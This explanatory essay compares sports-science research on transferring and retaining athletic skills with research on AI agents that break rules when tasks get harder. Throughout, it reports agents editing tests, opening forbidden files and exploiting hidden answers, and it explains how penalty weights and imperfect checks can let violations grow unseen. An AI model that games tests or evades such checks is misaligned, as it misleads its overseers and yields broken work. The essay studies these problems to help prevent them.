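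Benjaminse and colleagues concluded that better landing technique had carried over to the cut. The groups differed significantly in how far they bent their joints, but not in knee moments (the turning forces on the joint) or the force from the ground. Benjaminse and colleagues had predicted "reduced load at the knee" and treated the prediction as confirmed, even though the control group had the lowest average ground force among both men and women.

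The joint angles also give only partial support. Women in the video group bent their knees and hips more than women in the control group. Men in the control group bent their hips as much as men in the video group, and their knee bend did not differ significantly from that of any other group. Many of the significant differences involved the internal-focus group, whose athletes could have been stiffer because they were told to straighten their knees quickly.

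The study also had no baseline for cutting, as Benjaminse and colleagues acknowledge, and the comparisons within each sex involved only about five people per group. The women who watched the video may already have bent their knees more when cutting before they saw it. The results therefore suggest that copying a video changed how women moved in a harder task, but they are not evidence that it made the task safer. Every group went from the easier movement to the harder one, so the study could not test whether that order helped.

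Unlike the jump landing, the cut was a new movement and required the athletes to react to a late signal. In *Effects of Open Skill Visuomotor Choice Reaction Time Training on Unanticipated Jump-Landing*, Friebe, Engeroff and colleagues (2021) kept the movement the same and varied only when the signal came. They had 37 active adults jump and land with one foot in front of the other. A screen showed which foot to put forward either before the jump or just after takeoff, about half a second before landing. With the late signal, all groups landed on the wrong leg more often. Before any training, the groups' peak landing force was also 15% to 20% higher on average with the late signal, though the increase was significant only in the control group.

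Landing on the wrong leg is a failure to do the task, which is different from doing it unsafely. Landing force is closer to a measure of safety, but the evidence that it increases is weaker.

Friebe and colleagues then gave two of the groups twelve sessions of reaction training. A light showed which of five pads to hit. One group used their hands and the other used their feet. Both groups got faster at the drill, but neither improved more than the untrained group in landing errors or landing force.

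Training under distraction might prepare athletes better. Hamoongard, Hadadnezhad and Abbasi (2022), in *Effect of combining eight weeks of neuromuscular training with dual cognitive tasks*, studied 30 futsal players whose knees tended to collapse inward when they landed. Half did balance and jumping exercises for eight weeks while doing arithmetic or other mental tasks. They ended up with better knee positions than the players who did no extra training. But no group did the exercises without the mental tasks, so the exercises alone may explain the improvement. The final test was a drop jump without distractions, so it did not show whether the players would keep their technique in a match.

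### Recovering from trips and slips

Research on falls more clearly compares a harder version of a practiced task with a different task. In *Differences in motor response to stability perturbations limit fall-resisting skill transfer*, Werth, Epro and colleagues (2022) tripped 20 adults eight times each as they walked on a treadmill, using a cable that briefly held back the left foot. The cable pulled with a force of 100 newtons for ten of them and 140 for the rest. Another ten walked without being tripped.

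The main measure was the margin of stability, which compares the position of the front foot with a point calculated from the position and speed of the body's center of mass. A negative margin means the body is moving too far forward for the foot to stop it. In the tripped groups, the average margin at the recovery step rose from −5.3 cm on the first trip to 1.3 cm on the eighth.

Everyone then faced two unexpected tests. One was a trip on an ordinary walkway, and both trained groups recovered with a better margin than the control group. This trip was much more destabilizing than the ones the weaker-pull group had practiced (the average margin when the tripped foot came down was −39.6 cm, against −14.5 cm in training), so their skill extended to a harder version of the same problem. The other test was a sudden release from a forward lean, which also required a quick step forward, but the trained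 groups did no better than the control group. Training with the stronger pull gave no advantage over the weaker pull in either test.

Werth and colleagues suggest that the skill transferred only when the recovery movements were similar. In the weaker-pull group, knee angle differed from the treadmill recovery for 27% of the step after the walkway trip and about 90% of the step after the lean. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only two transfer tasks. The groups were also small, although Werth and colleagues report no transfer to the lean across three of their studies, with 82 trained people and 67 controls.

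This suggests testing the repair agent on larger repairs separately from repairs that require new tools or permissions. An agent that leaves test files alone in a bigger project might still edit them through an unfamiliar tool.

Healthy young and older adults who practiced recovering from 24 slips in a single session kept some of their improvement for up to a year, according to experiments reviewed in *Perturbation-based balance training* (McCrum, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022). The sessions combined intense practice, a mixed order and continued repetition after people had succeeded, so it is unclear how much the order contributed. A later booster session improved retention in older adults but not in younger ones.

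McCrum and colleagues also found mixed evidence that practice transfers. People who had practiced on a sliding platform recovered better on a vinyl or oily floor, and some who had practiced slips recovered better from trips. But in several experiments, practice with trips did not help with other forward losses of balance.

### After the training ends

Landing technique seems to fade sooner than responses to slips. One reason may be that a stiff landing usually has no immediate consequence, whereas someone who responds badly to a slip starts to fall at once. In *Implicit video feedback produces positive changes in landing mechanics*, several hip and knee measurements improved during training but were back near their starting values a month later. *Observe, Practice, and Improve?*, a study of video training in soccer players, notes that other researchers justified prevention programs without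 measuring retention and may have overestimated the programs' effectiveness.

Athletes may keep improved technique longer after a longer program. In *Retention of movement pattern changes after a lower extremity injury prevention program*, Padua, Distefano and colleagues (2012) followed 140 soccer players aged 11 to 17 whose teams did the same warm-up exercises for either three or nine months. They analyzed the 84 players whose landing scores had improved by the end of the program. According to LER Magazine's *Single-season neuromuscular training benefits disappear three months later*, 33 of these had trained for three months and 51 for nine. Three months after the exercises stopped, the nine-month group had kept its improvement, but the three-month group had returned to its original scores.

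Choosing only players who had improved makes this result harder to interpret. Some of them will have improved by luck, and their scores would tend to fall back regardless of the training. This affects both groups, but it would exaggerate the difference between them if luck explained more of the improvement after three months than after nine. The longer program also provided more practice and spread it over more time, and the study can't separate those two effects. A developer could separate them by giving one agent a set of small repairs all at once and another agent the same number spread through later training.

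*The Effects of an Injury Prevention Program on Landing Biomechanics over Time* (DiStefano, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger and better controlled trial. The researchers recruited 1,104 new cadets at a US military academy and randomly assigned them by company to a prevention program or a standard warm-up. They tested a random subsample for up to eight months after the program. The figures below are average changes in peak landing force from before the program, scaled to body weight, so a negative number means a softer landing.

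| Months after the program | Prevention program | Standard warm-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.62 | −0.13 | 0.49 |
| 4 | −0.46 | −0.15 | 0.31 |
| 6 | −0.53 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| 8 | −0.11 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

By the eighth month, the program group was no longer significantly better than it had been at the start, and DiStefano and colleagues concluded that cadets would probably need maintenance training. But the program group's advantage over the standard warm-up group was as large at eight months as at two. Both groups were landing harder by then, so the decline may have had a cause other than forgetting the program.

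The program reduced landing force but did not improve the score for landing technique. In cutting, Benjaminse and colleagues had found differences in joint angles but not in forces. Researchers who use a single measure of safe movement can therefore miss a change or infer a benefit that another measure does not confirm.

It is also uncertain whether longer programs prevent more injuries. *Neuromuscular training for preventing knee injuries in female team athletes*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a 16% lower risk of injury with programs of up to 16 weeks and a 34% lower risk with longer ones. The estimate for longer programs was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and the difference between shorter and longer programs was not significant either (p = 0.37).

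A small amount of continued practice may be enough to preserve technique. *The Effect of Training Interventions on Change of Direction Biomechanics*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment by Weir and colleagues in which athletes trained for nine weeks with four 20-minute sessions a week, followed by 16 weeks of maintenance with three ten-minute sessions a week. After the maintenance period, the sideways load on their knees during an unanticipated sidestep was 26% lower, though the standardized effect was small (0.30). Athletes at higher risk of injury benefited more. The reviewers found no other study of maintenance training for changes of direction, so there is little evidence on how much practice athletes need to keep what they have learned.

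## Whether a rule learned on easy tasks extends to hard ones

Following a safety rule may take away none of an AI agent's reward on one task and most of it on another, whereas an athlete who learns to land softly can usually still jump as high. Suppose a developer takes the repair agent that edits tests in only 2% of small repairs and gives it large ones without further training. Its weights stay the same, so it can't have lost anything it learned, and its behavior on the large repairs depends on which policy it learned from the small ones.

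A model that repairs code could learn to leave the tests alone, or it could learn to do whatever scores best, which means editing the tests whenever an honest fix would score lower. On most small repairs an honest fix passes every test, so both policies lead to the same action.

Suppose the rule-keeping and score-seeking policies act differently on 2% of small repairs and 60% of large ones. The table gives the chance that the score-seeking policy would leave the tests alone on every repair in a random sample, which is 0.98ⁿ for n small repairs and 0.4ⁿ for n large ones.

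| Repairs in the sample | Small repairs | Large repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 40% |
| 4 | 92% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 67% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 13% | under 0.001% |

If the developer thought the two policies equally likely beforehand, 100 small repairs without a violation would still leave a 12% chance that the agent was score-seeking. Four large repairs without a violation would leave a 2.5% chance.

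The repair agent is harder to judge, because it does edit tests in 2% of small repairs. A score-seeking policy would produce that rate, but so would a policy that followed the rule except for random errors in one task out of 50. Measuring the rate on 10,000 more small repairs wouldn't distinguish the two, even though the score-seeking policy would edit tests in 60% of large repairs and the rule-following policy in only 2%. The developer could learn more by checking which small repairs the violations came from. If nearly all of them came from repairs in which an honest fix had failed, the agent is probably score-seeking.

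### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this ambiguity on purpose in simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the experimenters placed the coin at random, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

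Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Falling into a pit would instead have been a failure of capability.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In the repair example, where two tasks in 100 are informative, a developer who inspects 20 would probably see none, but a training run of 5,000 small repairs would include about 100. However, the informative CoinRun levels taught the right goal because the reward came from the coin. An agent learns from informative repairs to leave the tests alone only if the penalty for editing them exceeds the gain. Otherwise, it learns to edit them. The amount of variety an agent needs also differs between tasks. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents kept heading for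 the cheese's usual corner until the experimenters varied its position over quite a large area.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains mathematically why rare informative levels may not be enough. Ordinary training maximizes average reward. If every level is worth the same, a policy that fails only on the 2% of levels where two goals differ loses at most 2% of the maximum reward, so training that gets close to the maximum can still produce the wrong goal. The paper proposes training the agent to minimize its worst expected regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent trained this way can't neglect the rare levels. In grid-world tests, agents trained with existing regret-based methods were less prone to goal misgeneralization than agents trained on randomized levels, though the methods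 did not always find the ideal policy.

These methods need a reward that reflects the rule. If the reward for a repair is the share of tests passed, an agent that edits the tests and earns the full reward has zero regret.

The CoinRun experiment shows that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined. But the levels did not get harder between training and testing, so the experiment is not evidence that greater difficulty leads an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

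### Ability and rule-keeping

Researchers have studied more directly whether ability extends to harder tasks. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), language models fine-tuned on easy questions often did almost as well on hard ones as models fine-tuned on hard questions. One proposed reason is that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. But in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Llemma-7b, a mathematical language model, did worse when trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, or the reverse.

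Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets using results from thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. They divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap widened. With a wide enough gap, some models did worse than before fine-tuning.

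Human measures such as school grade and question length had little consistent relation to difficulty for the models. Earlier studies that relied on these measures may therefore have labeled many questions hard that were easy for models. But Kordi and colleagues trained models on small groups of questions, with only about 76 per group in the smallest dataset, which may have limited what the models could learn. For the repair agent, the number of files is also a human measure, so a developer could instead rank repairs by how often the agent completes them honestly.

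An agent might keep following a rule even on tasks it can't complete. Leaving a file alone takes no skill, so an agent too weak to finish a large repair can still do it. But the agent might also stop following the rule on tasks it is able to complete, because obeying can mean giving up more when the task is hard. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that greater ability can make a wrong goal more harmful, because an agent that predicts the results of its actions more accurately will also plan more competently toward that goal.

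There is some evidence that more capable agents cheat more. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents challenging tasks with a clue to a forbidden source of help, such as another candidate's answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three newer agents, and acted on a smaller share of those they found. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that less capable models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores on long coding tasks. But those gaps also include honest failures, which are likely to be more common in less capable models.

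### When honest success is impossible

Impossible tasks separate the two policies most sharply, because a score-seeking agent can succeed only by breaking the rule. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues created such tasks by changing the expected result of one test or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. When one test's expected result was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but on only 2.9% of short programming problems. Difficulty may explain this gap, but so may the fact that the software tasks involved many files and gave the agent more tools.

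Cheating also depended heavily on the instructions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time with a prompt that included instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. Both prompts forbade changing the tests. On the software tasks, a similar change of wording lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

Giving agents another way to finish worked better there. When GPT-5 could end a software task by flagging it for a human, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Without this option, the experiment kept returning failed submissions for another attempt, so some of the cheating may have come from the lack of an acceptable way to stop. By contrast, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found that prompts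 encouraging persistence led agents to commit more violations on tasks they could not complete within the rules.

A model's statements about what it would do are also poor evidence of how it will act on hard tasks. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks. A written dilemma resembles a very easy task, because the model gives up nothing by choosing the right answer.

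Impossible tasks are an imperfect test of whether agents follow rules, because an agent that finds contradictory requirements may decide that the task is broken and try to fix it. Phan and colleagues therefore designed CheatBench so that success would appear possible. In one task, an agent must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is allowed to read the metadata, but opening the file counts as cheating. Most prompts don't state the rule and instead imply it through a setting such as a job interview or a tournament.

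Phan and colleagues compared nine agents. Grok 4.7 had the highest overall cheating score, at 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 11.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in five of the ten categories, including software engineering, but 62% in mathematical research, where one task was to prove an open conjecture. Every agent scored at least 52% in that category. The difficulty of the mathematics may be one reason, but the categories also differed in how much they tempted agents to cheat. Phan and colleagues list difficulty among the factors that researchers still need to investigate.

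One of their transcripts shows a violation that followed honest failures. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein without help. After a checking tool had rejected seven designs, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next action.

### Raising the difficulty in steps

Researchers can see where violations begin by raising the difficulty of a single task in steps. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes experiments in which four models had to write a program that sorted lists within a time limit. The experimenters tightened the limit until no program could meet it without cheating. Each model made six attempts at each of four difficulty levels. Two of the levels were feasible and two were impossible.

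| Model | Hacks in 12 feasible runs | Hacks in 12 impossible runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 2 |

A developer who had tested only the feasible levels could not have distinguished GPT-5 mini from Llama 4 Maverick. But only half the runs explicitly prohibited changes to the tests, time limits or evaluation logic, and the prompt encouraged agents to consider every possibility. The feasible levels were also very easy, since Python's built-in sorting function was enough to pass them. The experiment therefore left out the tasks that matter most for the repair agent, where an honest solution is possible but unlikely.

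Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, covered more of that range. They gave five models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, along with files that revealed the solution or exposed a bug in the game. To make the puzzles harder, they cut the number of guesses in Wordle, a word-guessing game, from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty.

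This is the most direct evidence that difficulty itself matters, but it has limits. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The Tower of Hanoi also gets longer as it gets harder, from at least 7 moves to at least 127. Wordle avoids that problem because its harder levels allow fewer guesses, which makes the game shorter. But the Wordle prompt did not forbid reading other files, so an agent that opened the answer file had not clearly broken a stated rule. In a separate experiment, an explicit ban reduced hacking in all five models but did not eliminate it. Roth and colleagues varied the ban and the difficulty separately, so their experiments don't show whether the ban became less effective as the games got harder.

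*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar pattern in longer tasks. It tested 13 models on sequences of tool-using tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only while models can still solve the task honestly. Low cheating rates on ordinary tasks are therefore hard to interpret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon across 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, but that figure doesn't show how often the model would cheat when ordinary methods fail.

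Models do not always cheat more on harder tasks, partly because cheating can be difficult too. When Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle answer deeper in the file system or encrypted it, models used it less. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), deceptive answers became more common as questions grew larger. But in weaker models they declined again on the largest questions, where the models resorted to guessing.

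A larger task also isn't always harder. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents built machine-learning models from datasets that contained optional shortcuts. The share of solutions judged to be hacks fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. More data usually makes it easier to build a good model without cheating, so the tasks with the largest datasets may have been the easiest to complete honestly.

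*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty coding tasks and measured each task's difficulty by how much its scores varied. More models tended to try cheating on tasks with more variable scores. High variation may indicate that a task is at the edge of what a model can do. But scores don't vary when every attempt passes or every attempt fails, so this measure can't distinguish the easiest tasks from impossible ones.

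More violations on hard tasks can also reflect a lack of skill. In *Anchor* (2026), agents used business software to complete tasks with explicit requirements. When coding agents had five attempts per task, their success rate fell from 70.5% on easy tasks to 22.3% on hard ones, mainly because they violated the requirements. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) similarly found that agents planning trips satisfied fewer constraints when the task was longer or their tools were unreliable. An agent that exceeds a travel budget may simply have lost track of the total. To separate incompetence from score-seeking, researchers need a rule that the agent can always follow, such as not opening a particular file.

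### Whether bad habits carry over

Violations on easy tasks are more informative than compliance, because a strict rule-keeping policy would never break a rule, while a score-seeking policy would usually comply. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the stronger view that minor cheating is a warning about more serious settings. That view combines two predictions, that cheating will extend to harder tasks and to more harmful conduct.

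*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to cheat in a small testbed also cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and on harder problems from LeetCode. Every model's measured rate of cheating was lower on LeetCode than on HumanEval, and the highest LeetCode rate was 14%. However, the LeetCode measure covered only solutions that passed the visible tests, so the models may have made failed attempts to cheat that it missed.

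A habit can also persist without any training. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. Once a model had used the hidden answer, it almost always did so again. Remembering where to find the answer would have made repeating the hack easier, and the runs with an early hack may have been the ones most prone to hacking anyway.

The evidence that learned cheating extends to more harmful conduct is mixed. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training a model on invented tasks whose prompts explained how the reward worked and which commands were available. According to the title, the cheating generalized, but each task called for only a single reply. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating in code scored 0% on the main measure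 of broader misconduct, the same as a version trained on honest examples. However, an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active on the test prompts in the model trained on cheating, which the researchers regard as a possible early warning.

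## When breaking the rule pays more than the penalty costs

Once the repair agent starts training on large repairs, the rewards it earns there can lead it to break the rule it learned on small ones, even if it at first followed that rule everywhere. A penalty can prevent this, but one large enough for small repairs may be too small for large ones.

### How large the penalty must be

As Shen shows, the best honest attempt wins only when the penalty weight λ is larger than the reward gap. Suppose λ is 0.3.

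| Repair | Best honest reward | Best reward with edited tests | The same after the penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Leave the tests alone |
| Large | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Edit the tests |

Editing the tests earns 0.70 after the penalty on both the small and the large repair. Honest work earns less on the large repair, so editing the tests becomes the better choice there unless λ exceeds 0.60. A developer who tried several weights on small repairs would find that anything above 0.10 works, and would have no reason to go as high as 0.60.

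The condition identifies the best policy, but training may not find it, because reinforcement learning responds to the attempts the agent makes. Suppose a large repair has an honest fix that would earn 1.00, but the agent finds it only 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. The gap between the best attempts is then zero, so any penalty makes honesty optimal. But the agent's honest attempts average 0.40, while its attempts with edited tests earn 0.70 after the penalty, so training still pushes it toward editing. Training favors honest fixes only once they succeed more than 70% of the time. The penalty therefore needs to be largest when the agent has just started on hard tasks and is worst at them.

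The calculation so far assumes that the developer catches every violation. If a check catches only a fraction p of them, the expected penalty is pλ, so λ has to exceed the gap divided by p. For a gap of 0.60, λ has to exceed 1.20 if the check catches half the violations and 6.00 if it catches one in ten. False alarms raise the required λ further. If the check wrongly flags a fraction q of honest attempts, those attempts lose qλ on average, so (p − q)λ has to exceed the gap.

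The value of p may also change during training. Suppose the check catches every direct edit to test files but never catches a changed setting that skips the tests. If nine in ten of the agent's early violations are direct edits, p starts at 0.9. Training then makes direct edits rarer and changed settings more common, because only the direct edits are penalized. As p falls toward zero, the recorded violation rate falls too, and the developer may conclude that the penalty is working.

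### A penalty that adjusts itself

Instead of guessing λ, a developer can decide how much violation is acceptable and let training find the weight. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit on it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as

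maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_R its expected total reward, J_C its expected total cost and d the limit. If an attempt costs 1 when the agent edits the tests and 0 otherwise, J_C is simply the violation rate, and a d of 0.05 permits violations in 5% of attempts.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty. It trains the agent to maximize

J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

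For any fixed λ, this ranks policies in the same order as the simpler penalty R − λ·I, because the extra term λd is the same for all of them. The difference is that λ now changes during training. After each round, the algorithm measures the cost and sets

new λ = max(0, old λ + η·(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. λ rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation".

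The method is a standard baseline on robot benchmarks such as *CRAX* (2026), and *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied it to language models. It seems well suited to a curriculum, because the developer doesn't need to know in advance how large the gap will be on hard tasks. But the algorithm counts only the violations that the developer detects. If half of them are detected and the limit is 5%, λ starts rising only when the agent breaks the rule in more than 10% of attempts.

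### How the penalty can fade on easy tasks

Suppose the small repairs are easy enough that honest fixes pass every test. Editing the tests then adds no reward, and the agent stays within its limit without a penalty. Say the limit is 5%, the step size is 0.5 and the violation rate stays at 2%. Each update changes λ by 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.05), or −0.015, so λ falls from 0.300 to zero after twenty updates. The algorithm is working correctly, since these tasks don't require a penalty.

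If small repairs do have a reward gap, say 0.10, λ should not stay at zero for long. When λ is below 0.10, editing increases the agent's net reward, so violations eventually rise past the limit and push λ back up. In the long run, λ should hover around 0.10, still far below the 0.60 that large repairs require. Setting the limit at zero would prevent the decay, because measured violations can't fall below zero. But λ would then rise after every accidental violation and never come down, which could make the agent too cautious to finish its work.

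The agent now moves to large repairs with a gap of 0.60. To see how quickly the penalty recovers, assume that each update multiplies the odds of editing by e^(2 × (0.60 − λ)), a simplified version of how reinforcement learning favors the action with the higher reward. At first, the agent edits tests in 2% of large repairs. The table compares an agent whose λ has decayed to zero with one whose λ is still 0.30.

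| Update | λ, starting from 0 | Violation rate | λ, starting from 0.30 | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2% | 0.30 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 18% | 0.28 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 68% | 0.32 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 81% | 0.52 | 40% |
| 8 | 1.65 | 33% | 0.89 | 39% |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.6% | 1.17 | 13% |

By the time λ passes 0.60, the first agent edits tests in about four out of five attempts. With 100 attempts per update, it breaks the rule about 410 times over the whole table. The second agent breaks it about 240 times, and its violation rate never exceeds 44%. A fixed weight of 1 would have started lowering the rate at the first update. These numbers are invented and the model is simplified, and other step sizes would make the recovery faster or slower.

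However fast the agent learns, λ rises only when the agent breaks the rule more often than the limit allows. To raise λ from zero to 0.60 with a step size of 0.5, the excess violation rates must add up to 1.2. If each update uses 100 attempts, that is 120 violations beyond the permitted number. A larger step size would reduce that number, but it would also make λ drop faster on easy tasks.

Real implementations change λ in slightly different ways. *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for the SafePO software library, gives a starting λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. The library uses Adam, an optimizer whose steps are roughly as large as the learning rate while the cost stays on one side of its limit. At that rate, λ would need about 17 updates to rise from zero to 0.60.

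*Safe RLHF* instead updates the logarithm of λ, by an amount proportional to λ. In the example above, with the same step size, twenty updates on easy tasks would lower λ only from 0.30 to about 0.275. But if λ did become small, it would also recover slowly. With a constant excess cost, rising from 0.01 to 0.60 would take about 59 times as long as rising from 0.30 to 0.60.

### Evidence on changing penalties

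Experiments support parts of this account, though none tracks λ from easy tasks to harder ones. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average multiplier in simulated navigation and running tasks peaked early, at 25% to 46% of its allowed maximum, and then declined slowly. This matches the first half of the calculation, in which λ falls once an agent has learned to stay within its limit.

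Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) also observed delayed recovery in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Cost and λ rose and fell in turn throughout training, with λ lagging behind. They attribute the lag to the standard update, which adds up past violations and so responds only after they have accumulated. They also note that proofs that the method eventually works assume λ changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may break its limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

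*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on what happens when a new stage starts with too small a penalty. Chen and colleagues trained simulated robots on recorded data, then fine-tuned them through new attempts at the same task. In one task, the first stage produced a penalty weight λ of about 1,500 with one algorithm, but the second stage needed only about 0.65. When fine-tuning started with λ at zero, the robots committed many violations and learned more slowly. Starting at 0.65 kept violations under control.

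That result fits the prediction for the start of the hard stage, but the task did not get harder, and the experimenters had set λ to zero themselves. They had also adjusted the robots' estimates of reward and cost in a way that encouraged exploration, which made an early penalty more important. A direct test would train an agent on easy tasks until λ fell, then compare a hard stage that kept the low value with one that restored the earlier value.

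A burst of violations after a task change would not be enough to confirm the explanation. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports such increases in simulated robots even when the penalty is fixed, and leaves extending Lagrangian methods to changing tasks for future work.

Several methods can keep the penalty from being too weak at the start. Stooke and colleagues added a term that responds to the current violation rate and another that responds when the rate is rising, which reduced the swings in their experiments. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the weight fixed and applies the penalty whenever the expected cost exceeds its limit, so a long period of compliance can't lower the weight. A developer could also set a minimum for λ or keep a separate λ for each level of difficulty.

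Choosing the fixed weight or the minimum is still hard. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ on each of eight simulated robot tasks and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. Calculating λ exactly at every step doesn't solve the problem either. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution is zero when the cost is below its limit and the highest allowed value when the cost is above it, so the penalty would switch abruptly between the two.

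### Training with and without a penalty

Shen tested a fixed penalty on tasks designed to have a reward gap. Each task starts as a small simulated system that specifies exactly what each action does, how much reward it earns and whether it is a violation. Shen then runs two reference solutions. The first finishes the job within the rules, which shows that honest success is possible. The second breaks a rule and earns more than any honest solution could, which Shen checks by calculating the best honest reward or an upper bound on it. A language model then turns the system into a realistic assignment with tools and written instructions that state the limits.

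Shen built more than 800 tasks in eight families. The API family contains the tasks that limit calls to an outside service. In Allocation, the agent divides resources over several periods, and in Validation it repairs software and publishes evidence that the repair works. Shen trained the model with group relative policy optimization. In this method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored better than the rest of the group.

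The violation rate on API tasks was 75.0% after training on task reward alone and 8.3% with the penalty. The other measures suggest that the penalty did not just make the model overly cautious. Each figure below comes from 48 attempts, and a profitable violation is one that earned more than any honest attempt could.

| Measure | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
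| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the usual limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a raised limit (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

When Shen raised the limit, the penalized model used the extra calls and did almost as much work as the model trained on reward alone. It had learned to adjust to the limit in its instructions rather than to avoid the outside service. The model trained on reward alone also did more real work than the starting model, so a developer who measured only output would have seen an improvement and missed the violations.

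In the Validation family, training on task reward alone raised violations from 1 of 48 attempts to all 48. A copy trained on the same family with the penalty committed no violations in 48 attempts and still completed about 81% of the repair work, compared with only 7% for the copy trained on reward alone.

Training also produced violations where none had appeared before. On nine API tasks, the starting model stayed within the limit in all 36 attempts, while the model trained on task reward broke it in 32 of 36. The starting model's 36 clean attempts are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%. Even at 2%, about 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one violation for training to reinforce.

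Shen's experiments do not test the reward-gap condition, because they used only one penalty weight, 1, which could be far larger than the gap. In one billing task, the best honest reward was 0.87 and a run that broke the rules earned 0.91, so in theory a weight just above 0.04 would have been enough to remove the advantage of breaking them. Testing the condition would require training with weights above and below the gap. Shen's checks also recorded every violation from the agent's action history, which a developer may not be able to do for real work.

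### When only some tasks reward violations

In Shen's experiment, an agent broke its rules less often when most of its training tasks gave it no reason to, but it still broke them. Shen trained two copies on task reward alone, using the same 64 jobs. For the first copy, every task had a restrictive limit that made violations profitable. For the second, only 25% of tasks did, and the rest permitted the extra resource use. On API tasks with the restrictive limit, the rate of profitable violations was 81.3% for the first copy and 18.8% for the second. On Allocation, the rates were 37.5% and 25.0%.

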